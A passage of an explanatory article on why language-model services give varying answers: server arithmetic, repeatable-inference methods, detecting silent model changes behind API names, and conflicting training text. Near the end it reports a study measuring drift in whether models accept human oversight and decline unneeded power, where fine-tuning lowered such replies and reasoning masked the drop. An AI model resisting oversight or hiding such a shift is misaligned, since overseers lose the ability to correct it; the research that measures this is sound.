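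This is an idealisation, because real flips are not independent or equally likely at every token. In the Feynman test, a chance of 0.1 per cent per token would have made about 97 of the 1,000 replies diverge within the first 102 tokens, and none did. Flips are likely only at the few places where two tokens are nearly tied. Even a long answer will therefore come out the same every time if it has no near-ties, and a short one may change if it has a near-tie at the first word.

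### Effects on accuracy and length

Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce thousands of tokens, so they should be especially vulnerable. Yuan and colleagues tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025). They gave maths and programming problems to two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at a temperature of zero. They ran each model in 12 setups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They tested every setup in three number formats, including FP16, which is also a 16-bit format but slightly more precise than BF16.

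The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 setups for one model of each kind. Accuracy is in percentage points and length in tokens. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | Format | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Answer length, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | BF16 | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| | FP16 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 5,990 |
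| | FP32 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | BF16 | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 |
| | FP16 | 0 | 0.36 | 48 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the top row as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". This is the spread between different setups, so it does not predict how much repeated calls to one server will vary. It also comes from a very small test, AIME 2024, where 9 percentage points is fewer than three problems. The same model's accuracy on MATH500 varied by only about 1 point. The comparison of response lengths is not quite fair either, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the ordinary ones only 2,048.

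A difference of a few points between two models on a small test may be due only to the hardware. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* recommends on its project page that anyone who publishes a score also state the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size.

An operator may run the same model in different number formats, such as BF16 on one server and FP16 on another. Du and colleagues compared these two formats on the same GPU. Across six models of up to 7 billion parameters, 49 to 100 per cent of prompts gave different text. With the smallest model, TinyLlama, 59 of 100 maths prompts diverged. In 30 of those, the top two scores at the point of divergence were exactly equal in BF16. Where the replies agreed, the top two scores were typically far apart.

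Overall accuracy can hide such changes, as it did with reworded prompts. Qwen2.5-3B answered 27 of 100 maths problems correctly in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 19 problems were right in only one of the two formats. For a Llama model that did better on the test, only 2 per cent of problems changed between right and wrong. Differences in text can also be harmless. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs, only 26 per cent were identical in the two formats, but 98 per cent had the same outcome when run. All these models are small, so the rates may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial services.

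A change in the prompt can look like a hardware effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared a Llama model on different GPUs. The model's standard template inserts the current date into the system prompt, and some tests ran past midnight. For prompts that would otherwise have given identical text, the change of date alone caused as many as 37.6 per cent of the outputs to differ between GPUs. They then fixed the date for all their experiments, and the same precaution makes sense for any comparison of two servers.

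### Making a server repeatable

A provider could process every request alone, but this would make the service far slower and more expensive. Several methods instead keep the batches and control the order of the additions.

Batch-invariant routines do their arithmetic in the same order for every batch size, even when another order would be faster. In a Thinking Machines test with a smaller Qwen model, standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved version took 42. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, have since added batch-invariant modes. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode produced 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second when all requests were available from the start.

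The slowdown also affects users who do not need repeatable answers. With 11 ordinary requests in a batch, Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to 415. They suggest that this slowdown may be why providers mostly use repeatable modes for debugging and verification.

LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, avoids this by generating tokens with the fast routines and then checking them. It recomputes a block of, say, 64 tokens in a calculation of fixed size, so the order of additions is always the same. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens to the user. At the first mismatch, it keeps the checked token, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with the checked ones, since small errors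 in them could change later tokens. More than half of requests passed every check. In the example with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, because only one request needed checking.

CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, processes each user's prompt alone, then generates the replies together in a batch with a fixed number of places, such as 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. This works because most standard routines treat every place in a batch alike as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun produced 15 to 324 per cent more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But the dummy entries waste a lot of computation on a quiet server, and CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode with a single active request and more than 64 places.

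Zhao and colleagues argue mathematically that CoRun's output is repeatable, but they tested this on only 32 prompts for each of three models, with replies of at most eight tokens. In the Feynman test, comparing only the first eight tokens would have shown no difference. However, they also checked that the probabilities of the chosen tokens matched exactly, which is a much stricter test than comparing text.

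Besides changing the batch size, a busy server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the existing repeatable modes still give identical results under these conditions. For one Llama model, both vLLM modes and one of the two SGLang modes passed every comparison. For Google's Gemma3-4B, all four modes failed some comparisons of every kind, including those that changed only the batch. The tests compared the scores of all tokens bit by bit, so a failure does not mean that the text would have changed.

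Vosti is a serving system designed so that a computer can check a proof of its repeatability. One part of the proof shows that scheduling and stored results do not change the scores, and another shows that the GPU routines perform the same operations in the same order. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. However, it was slower than those modes at reading prompts, and slower overall than SGLang's repeatable modes. The proof relies on the compiler and the GPU working as expected, and the system runs on only one GPU.

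| Method | How it keeps the order fixed | Measured cost or gain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines | One order for all batch sizes | 24–36% fewer tokens per second in SGLang | Slows down every request in the batch |
| LLM-42 | Rechecks blocks of fixed size and redoes mismatches | 911 tokens per second against 931, with one repeatable request in 11 | Cost rises with the share of requests that need checking |
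| CoRun | Reads prompts singly; pads batches to one size | 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Inefficient when few requests are active |
| Vosti | Fixed routines, with a proof covering the whole server | Generates 1.4–3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes | One GPU; slow at reading prompts |

The speeds come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of the four methods guarantees the same answer after a change of GPU type or number format. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in FP32, which makes differences between GPUs rare but still possible. Cooper and colleagues went further and fixed the order of additions in the model's main calculations. Their results were identical to the last bit on three types of Nvidia GPU, and their system ran 1.17 to 3.1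 times as fast as LayerCast. Calculations in other parts of the model can still vary between GPUs.

### The case against repeatable answers

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that repeatability is the wrong goal, because a single fixed answer hides the range of answers a model could give. A model might give a safe reply every time at temperature zero but a dangerous one in 2 per cent of random draws, and a tester who looked only at the fixed answer would miss the dangerous one. The researchers would rather providers kept the distribution and meaning of answers stable than made every reply identical.

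This is a good argument against testing a model only at temperature zero, but a much weaker one against repeatable arithmetic, because a provider can offer both repeatable arithmetic and random sampling. CoRun, for example, ties the random draws to each request's seed, so a tester can run a question with 100 different seeds to see the range of answers and then replay any one of them exactly. LLM-42 lets customers request a repeatable answer for each request, and this option is off by default.

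Variation from server arithmetic is also a poor guide to the range of answers. If "Queens" and "New York City" were nearly tied in the Feynman test, random sampling at a temperature of 1 would have chosen them about equally often. The changing batches instead produced a 992-to-8 split, which reflects server traffic as well as the model's probabilities.

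## Testing whether the model behind a service has changed

A model's answers can vary with sampling, prompt wording and server arithmetic even when the model hasn't changed. But providers also change their services, often while keeping the name that users see. Drift is a change in a service's answers between two dates that is larger than its ordinary run-to-run variation.

### What can change under one name

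A provider can train the model further or replace it with another. To save money, it can store the parameters with fewer digits (quantization). It can move requests to different hardware or to servers with other settings. In a chat product, it can also edit the system prompt, change how long the model reasons before answering, or change how much of the earlier conversation stays in the input.

Some changes are unauthorised. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, and a member of its staff publicly blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

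Anthropic has described six changes to its services in unusual detail. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults on the company's servers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the programming tool Claude Code and two related products. The model names stayed the same throughout.

| What changed | When | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August 2025; last fix complete on 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
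| Server settings: out-of-place tokens received high probabilities | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Token selection: software sometimes dropped the most probable token | From late August 2025; reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Reasoning effort: lower default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Memory: software kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
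| System prompt: new limits on length | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### Three server faults in 2025

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. If one message went to the wrong server, the next messages in that conversation probably did too, so some users had a run of bad replies while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message.

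A tester could easily have missed the misrouting. If each new chat had an independent 16 per cent chance of reaching the wrong servers, eight chats would all have reached the right ones 25 per cent of the time (0.84^8). If the chance were 0.8 per cent, all eight would have reached the right ones 94 per cent of the time. The chance of detecting it also depended on where the tester bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

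The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.

In the third bug, the model calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the software that prepares programs for Google's chips converted some operations to the more precise FP32. The token with the highest probability could differ between the two formats, and it sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in the fast approximate method used to find the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Ordinary rounding differences matter only when two tokens are nearly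 tied, but this bug could remove a token that was far ahead.

### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic says that the 2026 changes did not affect its API. A developer who tested the same models through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though Claude Code users had good reason to complain.

The company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. The company's own tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, which it accepted in exchange for faster replies. It reversed the decision after users objected.

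The memory fault came from an attempt to save computation. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted older reasoning again at every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had taken earlier steps, and users reported that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

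The new system prompt set limits of 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. The aim was to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but these limits, together with other prompt changes, made the model worse at programming.

### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

In both years, users complained before the company found the cause, and the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the 2025 faults partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final result may record a success. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

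A small share of bad replies also hardly moves an average. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, and each gets a wrong answer instead of a right one, accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. That is less than the standard error of 1.3 points on a test of 1,000 independent questions with an accuracy of 80 per cent.

In 2026, problems were hard to detect because staff and tests did not use the product as customers did. The memory fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that started each task in a new session could not trigger it. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, made the fault harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The system prompt had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers later removed its lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one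 of which showed a drop of 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. This did not prevent the problems of the following spring, probably because they arose in the product rather than on the servers that run the model. Anthropic wrote both reports itself, and outsiders cannot check some of its claims, such as that the API was unaffected.

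### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the best-known claim that a model had deteriorated. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that they also measured how often a version contradicted itself when asked again. They reported rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent, which are too low for repetition alone to explain a change in most of the answers.

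The dispute was about what the changes meant. One task was to say whether a number is prime. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so its accuracy on the test fell. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers instead, the decline disappeared.

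A program that always answers "prime" would score 100 per cent on the original test, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, although neither can tell the two apart. On an equal mix of primes and composites, both would score 50 per cent. The test had detected a change in the model's default guess, which looked like a loss of mathematical ability.

AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time* makes the general objection that a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while fine-tuning strongly affects how it responds to a given prompt. In their summary of the debate, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence of lost capability, but found that some prompts needed slight changes to get the same performance. The programming test had a similar weakness. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, the researchers checked whether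 the code ran but not whether it worked as intended.

The objection is convincing about ability, and Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it is very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. But the objection doesn't help a developer whose software still sends the old prompt and now gets a different answer. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but he still complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed without documentation (Willison, 2023).

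The comparison also provides little evidence about secret changes, because it used two versions that OpenAI openly labelled as different, as Chauvin and colleagues note. Detecting a change behind a single model name requires repeated measurements, and most methods for this differ in how much the provider has to reveal.

### Methods that compare replies

The simplest method needs only the text of the replies. The tester runs a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and runs it again later. It is best to compare the results question by question, not just by overall accuracy. Chauvin and colleagues tested a version of this with 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. If a_p is the share of right answers to question p on the first date, b_p is the share on the second, and P is the number of questions, the score is

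S = (1/P) Σ_p |a_p − b_p|

The main drawback is cost. Asking each of the 100 questions just once an hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Model Equality Testing, by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2025), also uses only text, but it does not need right answers. It asks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. In the set-up that Chauvin and colleagues tested, the tester collects replies of 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts at a temperature of 1, then compares pairs of replies position by position. If s_AA and s_BB are the average similarities within the first and second sets, and s_AB is the average similarity between them, the test statistic (the squared maximum mean discrepancy) is

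MMD² = s_AA + s_BB − 2s_AB

This measure is twice the penalty that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used to compare two chatbots, but it compares one service on two dates. It is close to zero if the service has not changed. But at a temperature of 1, replies to the same prompt already differ a great deal, so a small change in the model is hard to detect.

### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the chosen token along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These log-probabilities directly show small shifts in probability that would take thousands of replies to detect from the text.

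Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities. Server arithmetic makes these values fluctuate, so on each of the two occasions being compared they repeat the request several times and average each token's log-probability. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a token's two averages, averaged over all tokens. Suppose token A averages −0.5 in June and −0.6 in July, and token B averages −1.2 and −1.0. The differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so the statistic is 0.15.

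To judge whether 0.15 is large, they pool all the samples, randomly split them into two equal groups, and recalculate the statistic. They repeat this many times. If only 1 per cent of the random splits give a difference of at least 0.15, chance is an unlikely explanation.

They compared the three methods on TinyChange, a benchmark they built by making small changes to open models. It contains 58 variants of each of five models, which have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants were trained for 1 to 512 extra steps, with one example per step. Others have random noise added to their parameters or have had some parameters removed (pruning).

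Each method's result is an AUC, the probability that the method scores a comparison between the original and a variant higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, the algebra benchmark 0.878 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. The 95 per cent intervals of the first two overlap, so tracking was not clearly better than the benchmark overall. But tracking was far cheaper, at 14 cents a year for one request an hour, and better at finding the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1 per cent of a model's parameters, while the algebra benchmark needed about 6 per cent to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed 50 per cent.

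The comparison is somewhat unfair to Model Equality Testing because TinyChange rewards detecting tiny changes. A tester who only wants to know whether a provider has switched models may not need that sensitivity.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 real endpoints (the addresses and model names through which providers serve models) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes (0.86 per endpoint per year), 34 of them in models with public parameters. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule would have missed most subtle changes.

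Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, because the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

The method also depends on what providers allow. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, or 23 per cent, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to reject one-token requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter and required at least 16 tokens, which makes each check more expensive.

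### B3IT: watching tied tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs no log-probabilities. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score, so even a slight change to the model will break the tie.

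The procedure has four steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero, and keep those for which the first token of the reply varies. These are the border inputs.
2. Send each border input 50 times and record how often each first token appears. This is the reference.
3. Later, send each of five border inputs three more times.
4. Compare the new shares with the reference. If p_i and q_i are the old and new shares of token i, the difference for one prompt is the total variation distance, ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|. The final score is the average over the five prompts.

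The coarse rounding of 16-bit numbers makes exact ties between the top tokens common, although in theory they should almost never occur. On a busy server, the changing batches determine which of the tied tokens the model outputs.

Low temperatures make small changes to a model easier to detect. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the score of one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, too small a change to detect with a practical number of samples. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73 per cent, and at 0.001 to 99.995 per cent.

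The general rule for two tokens follows from the softmax formula. If p is the probability of the first token, T is the temperature and δ is the small change in its score, the squared ratio of signal to noise for a single sample is

SNR² = δ² p(1 − p) / T²

The signal is the change in probability, and the noise is the random variation between samples. When the tokens are tied, p is one half at any temperature, so the ratio is δ²/4T² and grows without limit as T approaches zero. If the scores differ, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as T falls, which outweighs the division by T². For example, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raises the ratio from 0.25δ² to 25δ² for a tie, but reduces it from about 0.2δ² to 0.005δ² when the scores differ by 1. This is why Chauvin and colleagues look for ties first. An ordinary prompt at a temperature of zero is poor at detecting a small change because the model picks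 the same token before and after it.

One prompt is not enough to show that a model has changed. If two tied tokens each appear half the time, three new samples from an unchanged model will all show the same token with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25 per cent. A changed model that now strongly favours one token would give the same result. With five independent prompts, an unchanged model will give three matching samples on every prompt only 0.25⁵ of the time, or about 0.1 per cent.

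The false alarm rate also depends on how the test combines the prompts. The simplest rule in the theory is to report a change whenever a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. With five prompts, three new samples per prompt and evenly split references, this rule would raise a false alarm about 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The experiments instead use the average distance across prompts. In the same case, a prompt's distance is 0.5 if the new samples all agree and 0.17 if they split two to one, so the average for an unchanged model is about 0.25.

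At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a tester who checked one endpoint every hour and reported a change whenever all five prompts each gave three matching samples would get eight or nine false alarms a year. A real change should persist, so it makes sense to wait for several alarms in a row. In practice, the two tokens in a tie are also not always equally likely. In the Feynman test at Thinking Machines, the first split was 992 to 8, and three samples from a prompt like that would rarely include the second token.

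On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, which the researchers adapted to a temperature of zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of extra training with an AUC of 0.87.

| Method | What the provider must reveal | What the tester compares | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
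|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rerun | Text | Right answers per question | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Similarity of whole replies | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | Average value for each token | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text, with temperature near zero | First tokens on tied prompts | $2.20 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The first three cover one reply to each prompt every hour. B3IT's cost comes from a separate experiment and covers three replies rather than one. Other methods find sensitive prompts using the model's parameters, which a customer of a closed model does not have.

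### B3IT on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 commercial endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 53. They checked these 53 once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for an equal period. Eight endpoints met this condition.

A public changelog directly confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the services Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. They may be related to Together's redirection of the same model to a later version, listed in its changelog on 23 January, but Together is a separate company from those two services. The other five changes have no public explanation.

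The match shows that B3IT can detect a replaced model on a live service. We don't know how often it misses changes or raises false alarms there, because nobody outside the providers knows when the other endpoints changed. A real change could also fall below the threshold of 0.5. For example, if two tokens have reference shares of 60 and 40 per cent and the model then always gives the more common one, the distance is only 0.4.

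Border inputs are fairly easy to find on most endpoints. A later search of 131 mostly cheap endpoints found at least one on 78 per cent of them. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token it produced. A tester also has to be able to set a low temperature, which is not possible for Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter's documentation. If a provider made its arithmetic fully repeatable, the model would produce the same first token for a given input every time at a temperature of zero, and this search would find no border inputs. A temperature slightly above zero would probably still reveal exact ties between tokens.

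Neither B3IT nor log-probability tracking identifies the cause of a change, because new hardware and new training can both move the scores. Both methods examine only the start of a reply to a meaningless prompt in a new conversation. They could not have detected Anthropic's memory fault, which occurred only in long sessions with a break in them, and would probably have missed the routing fault while it affected only 0.8 per cent of requests. They also do not show whether the model still correctly answers the questions the user cares about.

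### Stating the smallest change a test can detect

To find out whether a change matters, the tester has to measure the behaviour of interest before and after it. If the two measurements agree, the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. Kaplan, in a paper from October 2026, shows how to calculate the smallest change that a test can reliably detect.

He studies disposition drift, a change in tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or accepting shutdown. He wrote 30 questions on whether a model declines power or resources it does not need, and 30 on whether it accepts human oversight. Each question has six paraphrases. He also used 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. Another language model sorts the replies into categories, and the result is the percentage that are acceptable.

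Kaplan first compared each model with itself by running each of 40 combinations of model and settings twice. On the questions about power and resources, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The smallest detectable change then follows from the standard error (SE) of the difference between two versions:

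minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of this size. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Extra paraphrases help less than extra questions because a model tends to answer all versions of a question the same way.

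For the questions about power and resources, the smallest change the test could detect was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from random variation in the models' replies and little from the judge model that sorted them, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better judge.

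By the same calculation, an ordinary benchmark can miss a moderate decline. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 500 independent questions correctly and is later tested on 500 new ones. The standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, so the smallest detectable change is about 7 points. Detecting a drop of 3 points would take about 2,800 questions on each date. Using the same questions both times usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

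Detecting a change in very rare behaviour requires even more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

A test that finds no change can still limit how large the change could be, but only for the settings it used. Kaplan trained one version of Qwen on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two differed by 1.2 points on the questions about power and resources, and the 90 per cent interval lay within 3 points of zero. With reasoning off, the rate of acceptable replies was 30 points lower for the version trained on harmful advice. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of this effect, and a tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed almost all of it.

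The study used two small open models that Kaplan had altered on purpose, so it has not yet shown that the method works on commercial updates. Results for the same model also varied by up to 3 points between server instances, about as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. Comparisons of a commercial service on two dates would have the same problem, since the tester can't choose the server.

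### What a pinned version guarantees

A pinned model name refers to one particular release, usually by a date or number, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An unpinned name, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", can switch to a newer model at any time. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through an unpinned name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

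Pinning protects against routine upgrades of this kind, and there is some evidence that it works, at least at OpenAI. Chauvin and colleagues observed 19 OpenAI endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for a combined 6.9 years and found no changes. But that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, and their threshold would have missed small changes.

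Customers cannot inspect the parameters on the provider's server, so they have to trust that a pinned name still refers to the same model. Together AI redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to another model, even though the name includes a version number. The company published the change, but software that kept sending the old name would have received the new model's answers without any change to its own code.

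Pinning a model's name does not keep the hardware, number format or routing the same, even if the parameters don't change. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers changed replies without any new training of the models. Models with public parameters have the same problem, because two companies can run the same file with different software and precision. Pinning an API model also doesn't prevent changes to a chat product built on it, because the product's system prompt, memory and default reasoning effort can change separately.

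Someone who needs stronger guarantees can run an open model on their own hardware and avoid changing the software. Customers of a hosted service should pin the version where possible and save dated replies, with the settings used, while the service is working well. B3IT, log-probability tracking and repeated benchmarks need a reference from before the change, which may be impossible to collect once the provider has replaced the model.

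## How ambiguous and contradictory sources make answers unstable

A service can give conflicting answers even when its model, prompt and servers stay the same, because the text the model learned from or retrieved does not support a single answer. This happens for four main reasons.

A question may have several readings. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking what "CI" means in the police. Both "confidential informant" and "circle inspector" are correct answers.

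Sources may disagree because the answer has changed over time. When the same researchers searched for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, they found 35, 37 and 38 on different pages, depending on when each page was published.

Reliable sources may disagree. For example, one page on fasting and diabetes cited small studies that found weight loss and a lower need for insulin, while another advised people with diabetes not to fast.

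Finally, a fact may be so rare in the training data that the model guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

### How conflicting training text divides probability

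Pretraining raises the probability of whatever came next in the training text. Suppose a share q of the texts on some question give answer A and the rest give answer B, and nothing else in the texts distinguishes the two groups. If the model gives A the probability p, its average loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The training loss is smallest when the probability the model assigns to an answer equals the share of training texts that give that answer. If 60 per cent of the texts give A as the answer, an ideal model will therefore assign A a probability of 60 per cent.

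At a temperature of 1, two runs of this model agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). At 0.5, the probabilities become 69 and 31 per cent, and two runs agree about 57 per cent of the time. At zero, the model always answers A, so a tester cannot tell a 60/40 split from a 99/1 split.

The exception is a near-tie, where small differences in server arithmetic can change which answer scores higher. These differences are usually too small to reverse a 60/40 split, where the scores are 0.41 apart, but they can reverse a 51/49 split, where the scores are only 0.04 apart.

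### Testing the prediction

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how closely real models follow the shares in their training text. He trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(false_i))

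The sum covers every wrong solution his program could have generated for the problem. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent.

When the wrong solutions to each type of problem followed one consistent false rule, the share was close to 50 per cent. It was 49.3 per cent for a model with 86 million parameters, counting only solutions of equal length, and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on similar data. When the errors were random, the correct solution did better, with 59 per cent in the 86-million model and 55 to 57 per cent in the larger ones. Training thus favoured the truth slightly over scattered errors, but usually not over a consistent falsehood. (In one experiment, the correct solution did hold 56 per cent against a single false rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for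 this.)

Errors scattered across many wrong answers also do less harm at low temperatures. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 50 per cent and ten wrong answers have 5 per cent each. Greedy decoding always picks the correct answer, while sampling at a temperature of 1 gives a wrong one half the time. If all the errors were the same wrong answer, it would tie with the correct one at 50 per cent.

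Krestnikov also varied the proportions of correct and incorrect solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one kept 36 per cent of the probability, well above its 20 per cent share of the text. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the same false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 per cent of comparisons. This rose to 90 per cent of comparisons when 80 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule. These last two figures show only how often the false solution was more probable, so they don't show whether the model split its probability 60/40 or 80/20.

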